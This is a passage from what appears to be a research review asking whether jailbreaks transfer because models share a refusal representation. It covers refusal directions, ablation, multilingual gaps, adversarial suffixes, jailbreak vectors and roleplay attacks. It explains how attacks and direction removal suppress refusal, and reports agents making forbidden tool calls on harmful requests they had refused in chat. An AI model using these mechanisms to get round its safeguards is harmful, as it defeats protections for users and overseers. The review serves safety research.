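The overlap was asymmetric. A simple classifier trained on the activations for safety refusals also distinguished knowledge refusals from their answerable near-copies, with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the model computes the decision to refuse first and the grounds for it in later layers. If they are right, two models could share the decision to refuse but differ in the grounds, or the reverse.

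### Register and danger

A difference of averages includes every consistent difference between two sets of requests, including those unrelated to harm. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, and the two sources may differ in topic and style. The refusal direction may therefore reflect the register of a request, such as whether it is a command or a plain statement, more than its danger. This would undercut premise 3, since two models could have similar "refusal" directions merely because both had learned to distinguish styles of writing.

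The strength of this objection depends on how researchers compute the direction. Some compute it from stock phrases of apology and agreement rather than from requests. Apologies and offers of help differ in style as well as meaning, so such a direction could well respond mainly to register. But that would tell us little about the direction that Arditi and colleagues computed from requests and selected for its effect on refusal. Testing their direction would require varying register and danger separately, then measuring both activation along the direction and the model's refusals.

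Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) come close to such a test in *Which Words a Model Fears*, though they use their own direction. They added single words to 96 requests, using 24 pairs of a harm-related word and a neutral word of the same length. Subtracting the activations within each pair cancels the effects of the request and its register. After this subtraction, 21 of the 24 harm-related words shifted the activations in nearly the same direction. In all eight models they studied, steering along this direction raised refusal and steering against it lowered refusal. A direction that controls refusal can therefore come from harmful associations alone.

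Register still affected refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of some 71,000 words moved one of the models along this direction. Words for styles of writing were at the opposite end from slurs and words for violent crimes, and adding the style words lowered refusal. The direction seems to reflect associations with harm and with style, which often accompany danger but can be separated from it. It does not measure the danger of a request, since adding a harm-related word with no role in the request raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

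All eight models had a direction of this kind, but the words that moved them along it differed considerably. The rank correlation between the first model's word ranking and those of the other seven ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Five models that react differently

Research on agents most directly challenges the idea that all models refuse by one mechanism. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction in each of five models from different developers. They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests before and after ablation, and harmless ones after steering.

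| Model | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after ablation | Refusal of harmless requests after steering | Side effect of ablation (limit: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 68% → 33% | 41%, with half the outputs garbled | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 33% | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 1% | 11.34 |

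Ablation lowered refusal sharply in Command R7B and less in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Removing a random direction instead changed refusal by only one or two percentage points. (Plain ablation made Gemma's output unusable, so its refusal rate after ablation comes from a corrected version of the direction.)

The last column suggests a partial explanation. It gives the average change that ablation causes in a model's next-token predictions on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction that scored 0.1 or more, because removing it affects much more than refusal. Gupta and colleagues instead chose the layer where harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, and only Command R7B's direction scored below 0.1. Other layers in Qwen and Llama would have given directions that scored below 0.1, but none of the layers they searched in Mistral or Gemma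 did.

Qwen and Gemma models in general are unlikely to refuse by a different mechanism. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose directions by their effect on refusal, with a limit on side effects. Removing these directions made the older Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answer around 90% or more of harmful requests in most languages. How the direction was chosen probably accounts for much of the difference in results, though the newer models may also have changed.

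Gupta and colleagues' results show that the difference between harmful and harmless requests does not have the same effect on refusal in every model and at every point where it is measured. The same calculation gave a direction whose removal halved refusal in one model and increased it in another. Two models could therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in similar ways but use that separation differently, so similar activations alone would not establish that they refuse by the same mechanism.

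The study also shows that refusing in words differs from not taking an action. When Gupta and colleagues gave the models tools, such as ones for placing trades or changing a student's grade, the models made a forbidden tool call for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Activation along the refusal direction fell in four of the five models once tools were available, and lower activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring activation to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. This is another reason to treat prompt injections as weak evidence about refusal.

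### Languages inside one model

A shared representation is easier to look for in a multilingual model. Requests in English and Thai pass through the same weights, so researchers can compute a direction from requests in one language and apply it directly to requests in the other.

Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction derived from English raised compliance with harmful requests in every language and every model. They repeated the test in three models with directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai, and each worked almost as well in other languages as in its own. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

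Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 2% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Even where the directions were parallel, the models often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when points form two perfectly separate groups and about 0 when the groups overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. A harmful request can therefore fail to trigger a refusal because the model does not separate it clearly enough from harmless ones, even though the direction that produces refusals is intact.

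With only one language in which the models mostly failed to refuse, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Yoruba was a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen 2.5 14B. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Compliance cannot rise much above 92%, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each direction used up:

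$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A value of 1 means that ablation eliminated every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The English direction scored above 0.8 in all four languages. The Belarusian direction scored almost as high in English and Belarusian, but only 0.56 in Tajik and 0.13 in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 in English and −1.30 in Bashkir, where removing it made the model refuse more often. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language. That seems a little too strong, because by the same formula the Tajik direction scored about 0.3 in English and 0.6 in Belarusian, although it had no effect in Tajik.

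These results come from one model and machine translations that no native speaker checked, but they suggest why a direction might fail to carry over. If a model answers nearly all harmful requests in a language, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests in that language cannot have much to do with refusal. Something similar could happen between two models if one has had much weaker safety training.

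The English refusal direction also works in Thai, but this does not imply that two separate models would share a direction. A single model processes both languages with the same weights, so a shared refusal mechanism is unsurprising. Separately trained models would have to arrive at the same mechanism independently.

### Harm, refusal and the link between them

The low silhouette scores suggest a model can have a working refusal mechanism and still not recognise harm clearly enough to trigger it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used steering to identify separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The paper reports that adding the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal directly, without reversing the model's judgement of whether the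 instruction was harmful. A model could also refuse an instruction it internally judged harmless.

The difference-of-means direction may not represent refusal alone. In most test sets, the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages includes both harm and refusal. To check how much the two differ, Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Its cosine with the original direction was between 0.69 and 0.86, so the two directions overlap heavily in these models but are not interchangeable.

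Some simple notation helps to separate what two models might share. Let $H(x)$ be how strongly a model represents the request $x$ as harmful, and let $R(x)$ be how strongly its activations point towards refusing. In the simplest picture, the model refuses when

$$R(x) = g(H(x)) + u(x) > \tau$$

where $g$ describes how recognised harm leads towards refusal, $u(x)$ stands for everything else that affects refusal, such as missing information, and $\tau$ is the threshold for refusing. The concept of harm is what determines $H$, the decision to refuse is the part of the network that acts on $R$, and $g$ is the link between them.

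The link between harmfulness and refusal can fail even when a model still represents harm. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models. In some languages, the classifiers reliably identified harmful requests even though the models often answered them. This does not prove that the models used that information, since a classifier can detect patterns that have no influence on the answer. Training also seems able to change the link. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely. The method improved safety without reducing general abilities.

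Two models could have the same concept of harm because they learned from similar text, even if their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. A prompt that hid the harm in a request might then work on both, but this would show nothing about how either model refuses. Two models could also share a decision to refuse, meaning that similar internal changes switch refusal on and off in each, while recognising different requests as harmful. Finally, the link between recognising harm and refusing could have the same gaps in both models. A prompt written in a form that neither model's safety training covered might then succeed on both, although each recognised the harm and could have refused.

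Premise 3 is about the decision to refuse and perhaps the link, but comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests may mainly detect a shared concept of harm. To tell these apart, researchers would need to include harmless requests that the models refuse and harmful requests that they answer. If two models' activations on such requests grouped together by whether the models refused, and not only by whether the requests were harmful, that would be evidence that the models represent refusal itself similarly.

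## What successful adversarial prompts do inside a model

If adversarial prompts succeed by changing the target model's representation of refusal (premise 2), a successful prompt should lower the model's activation along its refusal direction, and restoring that activation should bring the refusal back. In an early check, Arditi and colleagues found that a computed suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that follows the request, suppressed the refusal direction. But they studied only one suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B, because they had trouble finding suffixes that worked across many requests and several models.

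### How far a suffix pushes a request away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, repeated the check on a far larger scale. For each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model. Most of the study therefore concerns suffixes that work on new requests within one model, rather than transfer between models. Another language model judged the answers, and a human assistant agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

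They describe each trial by three numbers. Let $r$ be the model's refusal direction and $\hat r$ the same direction scaled to length one. Let $h_i$ be the activation at the end of request $i$, and $h_{ij}$ the activation once suffix $j$ follows the request. Then

$$s_i = h_i \cdot r, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = h_i \cdot r - h_{ij} \cdot r, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \big\| (h_{ij} - h_i) - \big(\hat r \cdot (h_{ij} - h_i)\big)\,\hat r \big\|$$

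The first, $s_i$, is how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction $r$. The second is the suffix push, which is how far the suffix moves the request back along $r$. If a request scores 5 without the suffix and 2 with it, the push is 3. The third is the sideways shift, which is the size of the change that remains after subtracting the movement along $r$.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from all three measures together and allows for differences in how easy the requests are and how strong the suffixes are. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

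| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 → Qwen | Qwen → Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request along refusal direction | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Share of variation explained | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
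| Trials | 990,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant.)

Within each model, suffixes with a larger push succeed more often. In Qwen, the fitted model predicts that an average suffix on an average request succeeds about 3% of the time, rising to about 39% if the push is one standard deviation larger. In Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the rate only from 0.14% to 0.41%, and the three measures leave most of the variation unexplained. The push is a much weaker predictor there, and other factors must determine which few attempts succeed.

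The sideways shift is less consistently related to success. On its own it rises with success in all four models, but once the regression accounts for the push, its coefficient is negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. A suffix's success hardly depends on how similar in meaning the request is to the one the suffix was computed for. Similarity alone explains at most 5% of the variation in any of the models.

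For computed suffixes, this is good evidence for premise 2, but the push could be more a sign that the attack has worked than the cause of its success. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured the push at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and at the layer where the refusal direction best controls refusal. A suffix that worked for a different reason earlier in the network would probably still leave a low refusal signal there, since the model is about to comply.

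*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) shows that the decisive change occurs at the template markers between the request and the answer. The experiment used 300 pairs of one successful and one failed attack on the same request. The experimenters took what the attention layers had gathered from earlier tokens at those markers in the successful run and copied it into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The copied material included everything attention contributed at the markers, so the result doesn't show that the refusal direction in particular was responsible.

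### The evidence between models

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues report transfer between separately trained models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with a hundredth of the trials. Like Qwen's own suffixes, those found on Llama 3.2 succeeded on Qwen more often when the push was larger and less often when the request lay further along the refusal direction. The push coefficients, 1.34 for the transferred suffixes and 3.05 for Qwen's own, are not directly comparable, because the standard deviation of push may differ between the two sets.

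No coefficient is significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 is the harder model to jailbreak, and almost no suffix from Qwen worked on it, so the regression had very little variation in success to explain. The negative push coefficient in that column therefore shouldn't count against premise 2, and the positive one in the next column is a single result from one pair of models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues do not state which model's refusal direction they used, and the strength of that single result as evidence about premise 3 depends on it. They probably used Qwen's, because they compare the result with Qwen's own pattern, and it would make little sense to multiply one model's activations by a direction from another model's space. If so, the coefficient describes how Qwen fails when a suffix works on it. It would look the same if Llama 3.2 represented refusal in an entirely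 different way, or if a random generator had produced a working suffix by chance.

If they had instead measured the push inside Llama 3.2, a positive coefficient would mean that suffixes which push Llama 3.2 further from refusal also do better on Qwen. This would bear more directly on premise 3, although a strong suffix may simply push every model further. A proper test would measure every suffix's push in both models, then check whether the two pushes agree more closely in some pairs of models than the suffixes' general strength predicts.

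*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* attributes failed transfer to adversarial text that draws the source model's attention away from the harmful intent of a request but does not have the same effect on the target model.

### Jailbreak vectors

Computed suffixes are only one class of attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many classes, including role assignments, instructions about style, and suffixes, across 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each class $j$ that worked on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector:

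$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( h(J_j(x)) - h(x) \big)$$

Here $J_j(x)$ is the request $x$ put into the form of class $j$, $h$ is the activation at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer, and $D$ is a set of 282 requests. The vector is the average shift in $h$ that class $j$ produces.

In the four models that were easier to break, the vectors of different classes had average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. As with the directions for different kinds of refusal, this similarity may partly reflect how the vectors are computed, because subtracting the same average over plain requests from each one can alone produce a cosine near 0.5. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery partly controlled for this by computing a vector for Italian translations of the requests, which did not work as jailbreaks. That vector's cosines with the others were markedly lower, even though it shares the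 subtraction. The control is only partial because a faithful translation may also change a request less than a jailbreak does.

The steering results are stronger. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector from the activations at every token while the model answered. In the four models that were easier to jailbreak, this cut the success rate from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%, averaged over each model's vectors. Subtracting a random vector of equal length left it at 57% to 71%. In three of these models, the vector from suffixes computed separately for each request stopped every tested jailbreak, including those in ordinary prose. In the fourth, MPT 7B, the vector from a single all-purpose computed suffix left about 2% of jailbreaks working. The three Llama models, which were harder to jailbreak, gave similar results, but from only 37 to 50 successful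 attacks each.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery infer that different classes share a mechanism, and they suspect that it consists of making the request seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering:

| | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
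| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

The figures are the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded. In the two Vicuna models, removing the harmfulness component eliminated most of the vectors' advantage over a random vector. In MPT it eliminated almost none, so some other component must restore refusal there. Removing harmfulness barely changed the cosines between the vectors, which suggests that most of their geometric similarity comes from components that don't restore refusal.

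These results do not establish a shared mechanism, however. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also found that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless questions. Jailbreak vectors in every model but MPT point partly away from that direction, so subtracting one adds some of it back. Adding enough will tend to make a model refuse, regardless of how the attack had made it comply. The experiment shows that the vectors of different classes contain a common component that can restore refusal, but not that every attack worked by removing that component. The intervention also affects more than refusal, since in Qwen, where it worked best, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points.

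How much a class of prompts lowered perceived harm did not predict its success either. The classes that lowered it most were not the most effective, and on Qwen one class that lowered it little was among the most successful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that suppressing perceived harm is central but cannot be the only mechanism.

Each experiment used a single model. A vector from Vicuna was never applied to Qwen, for example, so the study tests whether classes of attack resemble one another and is only indirect evidence about whether different models do.

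### Refusal-escape directions

If some attacks leave the model's reading of harm intact, there must be changes to the input that affect refusal by another path. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give such changes a precise definition. Let $X$ be the list of numbers that represents the prompt before the first layer, and let $y(X)$ be a score that rises as the model moves from refusing to answering. The gradient $\nabla y(X)$ is the small change to the input that raises the score fastest. Some input directions, which together span a subspace $U$, alter how harmful the model takes the request to be. Taking that part out of the gradient leaves

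$$R(X) = \nabla y(X) - P_U \nabla y(X)$$

where $P_U$ projects onto $U$. This $R(X)$ is a refusal-escape direction. If it is zero, no slight change that preserves the perceived harm can move the model towards answering, and if it isn't, such changes exist. In an ideally trained model it would be zero around every harmful request.

Chen and colleagues prove that the refusal-escape direction splits exactly into contributions from the parts of the network. One contribution, which they call the terminal source, captures the part of the choice between answering and refusing that the model's reading of harm does not explain. They also prove that if removing all refusal-escape directions and keeping benign behaviour unchanged require different things of the same layers, no single setting of the weights can do both. They do not show that this condition holds in any actual model.

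The researchers collected 100 pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for each combination of five models and five attack methods. They moved gradually from each request to its jailbreak and measured how much of the change in $y$ came through the refusal-escape direction. Nearly all of it did, for every model and method, and the terminal source contributed most consistently.

That uniformity is weaker evidence for a single route than it seems, because it comes largely from how Chen and colleagues chose $U$. For each pair, $U$ was a single direction, the gradient at the original request, with zeros wherever the jailbreak adds tokens. If an attack leaves the request word for word and only adds text around it, the change from one prompt to the other is zero at the request's own tokens, while $U$ is zero everywhere else. The change is then perpendicular to $U$ by construction,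 and the refusal-escape direction must account for all of it, whatever happens inside the model. The result can be informative only for attacks that reword the request.

The score $y$ also came from the difference between the two prompts in each pair, so the refusal-escape direction is different for every jailbreak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted these choices pair by pair and have not yet compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Their definition is useful because it states what an attack would have to do to bypass the recognition of harm. Experiments that measure harm independently are needed to test whether real attacks do this.

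### One route or several

Roleplay jailbreaks are a fairly clear case in which $H$ stays high while the link $g$ from harm to refusal weakens. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and took the difference between their average activations. They then measured how much of this difference remained when both requests were inside a roleplay. Where the roleplay had overturned a refusal, 75% to 80% remained at the tokens of the request, but only 9% to 14% at the tokens that open the answer.

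Roleplay weakened that link even when the attack failed. Where the model still refused, 26% to 30% of the contrast reached the start of the answer. Most of the loss therefore accompanied roleplay whether or not the attack worked, and successful attacks showed a smaller further loss. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast back, refusal returned in up to 100% of cases, though they tuned and tested this repair on the same requests. Related edits that they fixed in advance also raised refusal on new requests. One of these edits also raised refusal of benign requests, by 34 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87 in Gemma 2 9B, the same lack of selectivity that complicates the jailbreak vectors.

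Other classes of prompt have different effects. *HARC* compares three of them in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Successful persona prompts lowered activation along the refusal direction but left harmfulness high, much as in the roleplay study. Successful rewordings lowered harmfulness while the refusal direction stayed active. Requests disguised as code lowered both. The result for rewordings is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of premise 2, because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. In Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models the paper examines closely, recognition of harm returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it.

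Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue against a universal jailbreak mechanism. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods on five models, then trained classifiers to predict success from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was about 70% to over 80% on methods included in training. On a method left out of training, it was usually below 70% on average, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifiers carried over fairly well to new methods only in a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

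A classifier's failure on a new class of attack is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem. The classifier learns whatever best separates successes from failures in its training set, which could be a quirk of those attacks, and it may miss a weaker signal that all classes share. Steering is biased towards finding a single mechanism, because it can restore refusal without undoing what the attack did. So in the same model, Kirch and colleagues would tend to find several mechanisms, while Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery would tend to find one.

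The choice of layer also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery worked in middle layers, where an attack that reduces activation along one direction often reduces it along the other. *HARC* distinguishes its three classes in a layer where the directions have separated.

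Successful adversarial prompts most plausibly work in several ways, but in most cases the refusal signal is low by the time the model starts to write. A disguise can keep the model from recognising harm, a roleplay can weaken the effect of harm the model has recognised, and a computed suffix can lower the refusal signal more directly. If so, Premise 2 holds for computed suffixes and roleplay in small open models, but for disguised requests the refusal signal may change only because the model missed the harm. Nobody outside the companies can run these experiments on closed models, because the experiments require access to the activations.

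This picture weakens the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Any model that sometimes refuses must select between refusing and answering at about the point where its response begins, so a successful jailbreak will usually leave a low refusal signal there in both the source and target models. Finding that low signal in both is therefore weak evidence that they represent refusal in the same way. The computation before that point is better evidence, and it may differ between the two models even for the same prompt. For example, one model might fail to detect that a disguised request is harmful, while the other detects the harm and answers anyway.

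## What it means for two models to share a representation

Premise 3 is that the source and target models share a representation of refusal. Two models can share a representation in several senses, some much stricter than others, and adversarial prompts can transfer even when the models share one only in the weakest sense.

### Behaviour, arrangement and coordinates

Two models behave the same way if they give the same output for every input. For refusal, this means they refuse exactly the same prompts, including adversarial ones, though they may do so through quite different activations.

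Two models have the same arrangement if their activations form the same shape. Suppose both models process the same thousand requests, and each model's activations form a cloud of a thousand points, one per request. The clouds have the same shape if sliding, turning, mirroring and evenly resizing one of them can put each point on the point for the same request in the other.

Two models have the same coordinates if their activations match without rotation. A refusal direction copied from one would then work in the other unchanged.

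If $\phi(x)$ is one model's activation for the input $x$ and $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the other's, the same coordinates means $\tilde\phi(x) = \phi(x)$, and the same arrangement means

$$\tilde\phi(x) = c\,Q\,\phi(x) + b$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $b$ is a fixed shift and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

Separately trained models are unlikely to end up with the same coordinates, because training starts from random weights. The seventeenth number in an activation can have one role in one model and an unrelated role in another. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about how features are arranged relative to one another. Stevinson and colleagues' proof also required only a shared arrangement, since it allowed the feature directions of two models to differ by a rotation.

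The same coordinates imply the same arrangement, but neither implies the same behaviour, nor does the same behaviour imply either of them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for a network with two linear layers. The network turns an input $x$ into a hidden activation $h = W_1 x$ and then into an output $W_2 h$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same, because

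$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1\, x$$

but every hidden activation changes from $h$ to $Qh$. If $Q$ stretches some directions more than others, the arrangement changes too. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to build a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant.

Much of the freedom disappears if the network has to solve its task with the smallest possible weights. The training data then determine the arrangement, except for a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues found a similar restriction for networks that tolerate noise in their weights, but not for those that only tolerate noisy inputs or generalise well. Developers often penalise large weights during training, which may be one reason separately trained models arrive at similar arrangements. The proofs cover only linear networks, although simulations of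 non-linear networks agreed with them.

Identical activations can also lead to different behaviour, since the later layers may use them differently. The apparent conflict with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which derives functional similarity from representational similarity, comes from its definitions. They concern what someone could decode from the activations, whereas Braun and colleagues consider what the network does with them. For refusal, what the network does matters more, because a model can represent the harm in a request and still answer it.

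### Three measures of similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures how far two models agree about which inputs are close together. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs whose activations lie nearest to its own in model X, do the same in model Y, and let $m_i$ be the number of inputs on both lists. With $n$ inputs, the overlap is

$$S = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n\,k}$$

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none.

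Suppose that activations had only one dimension, and that two models placed five requests at these positions:

| | Forge a cheque | Write a phishing email | Give a recipe | Write a poem | Translate a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Model Y | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 13 |

With $k = 1$, forgery and phishing are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and the translation's nearest neighbour is the poem in both. The nearest neighbours of the recipe and the poem differ between the models. The overlap is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, while unrelated models would score 1/4 on average, because each request has four possible neighbours.

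The example also shows a weakness of the measure. Forgery and phishing are the only two harmful requests in the set, so any model that separates harmful from harmless requests would pair them. With a hundred harmful requests, nearly all the neighbours might differ between the two models.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the pairwise similarities at once. First subtract each model's average activation from its activations. Then make a table $K$ for one model, in which the entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of its activations on inputs $i$ and $j$, and a table $L$ for the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

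$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change their inner products, and multiplying them all by the same number cancels out in centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA can therefore detect that two models arrange their activations in the same way even when the coordinates differ by a rotation or a uniform scaling. Unlike some older measures, it changes when the activations are stretched more in some directions than in others, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

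Average cosine is the simplest of the three and the strictest about coordinates. It takes the cosine between the two models' activations on the same input and averages over inputs:

$$\mathrm{AvgCosine} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\tilde\phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x_i)\|\,\|\tilde\phi(x_i)\|}$$

Cosine similarity requires lists of equal length and compares them number by number. If one model's activations on two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other's are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the average cosine is 0 but centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the two measures together for this reason. If fine-tuning only rotated a model's activations, the cosine could fall to any value while CKA stayed near 1.

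None of the three looks at behaviour. The table shows what would happen to each if one started with two identical models and changed the second:

| Change to the second model | Outputs | Neighbour overlap | CKA | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random rotation of the activations, with later layers adjusted to compensate | same | 1 | 1 | near 0 |
| Uneven stretching of the activations, with later layers adjusted to compensate | same | usually below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
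| Same activations, but later layers use them differently | different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Scores that unrelated models would get

Raw CKA can be high for models that have nothing in common. If there are few inputs and many dimensions, random activations are nearly at right angles, so each input resembles only itself in both models. Both similarity tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes CKA high.

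Murphy and colleagues cite an approximation for the size of the effect. For $N$ inputs and random activations with $P$ dimensions in both models, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

With 100 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated sets of random activations would have a CKA of about 0.98. Murphy and colleagues compared brain scans with an image network's activations, and when they shuffled which scan belonged to which picture, the raw CKA hardly changed. Debiased CKA, a corrected version, fell to zero. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns of the same problem in research that uses CKA to check whether one language model derives from another, where small samples are common.

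The activations of real models are not random. They may vary mainly along a few directions, which would make the chance score lower than the formula suggests, so it is safer to estimate that score from the models themselves by shuffling.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that separately trained models come to share a representation. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data or from different media such as pictures and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as shadows of a single world outside.

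"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complex alternatives.

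They also work through an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best solution satisfies

$$\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ near $b$ and $P(a)$ is how common $a$ is in general. The right-hand side depends on the world and not on the network. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, a network that saw pictures and a network that read descriptions would reach the same inner products. They would thus have the same arrangement, though not the same coordinates.

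Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for each caption overlapped with a vision model's neighbours for the matching picture. But the overlap reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

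Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports a shared concept of harm more than a shared decision to refuse, since each developer trains refusal separately. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, and accept that systems built for special purposes may use shortcuts.

### Later corrections

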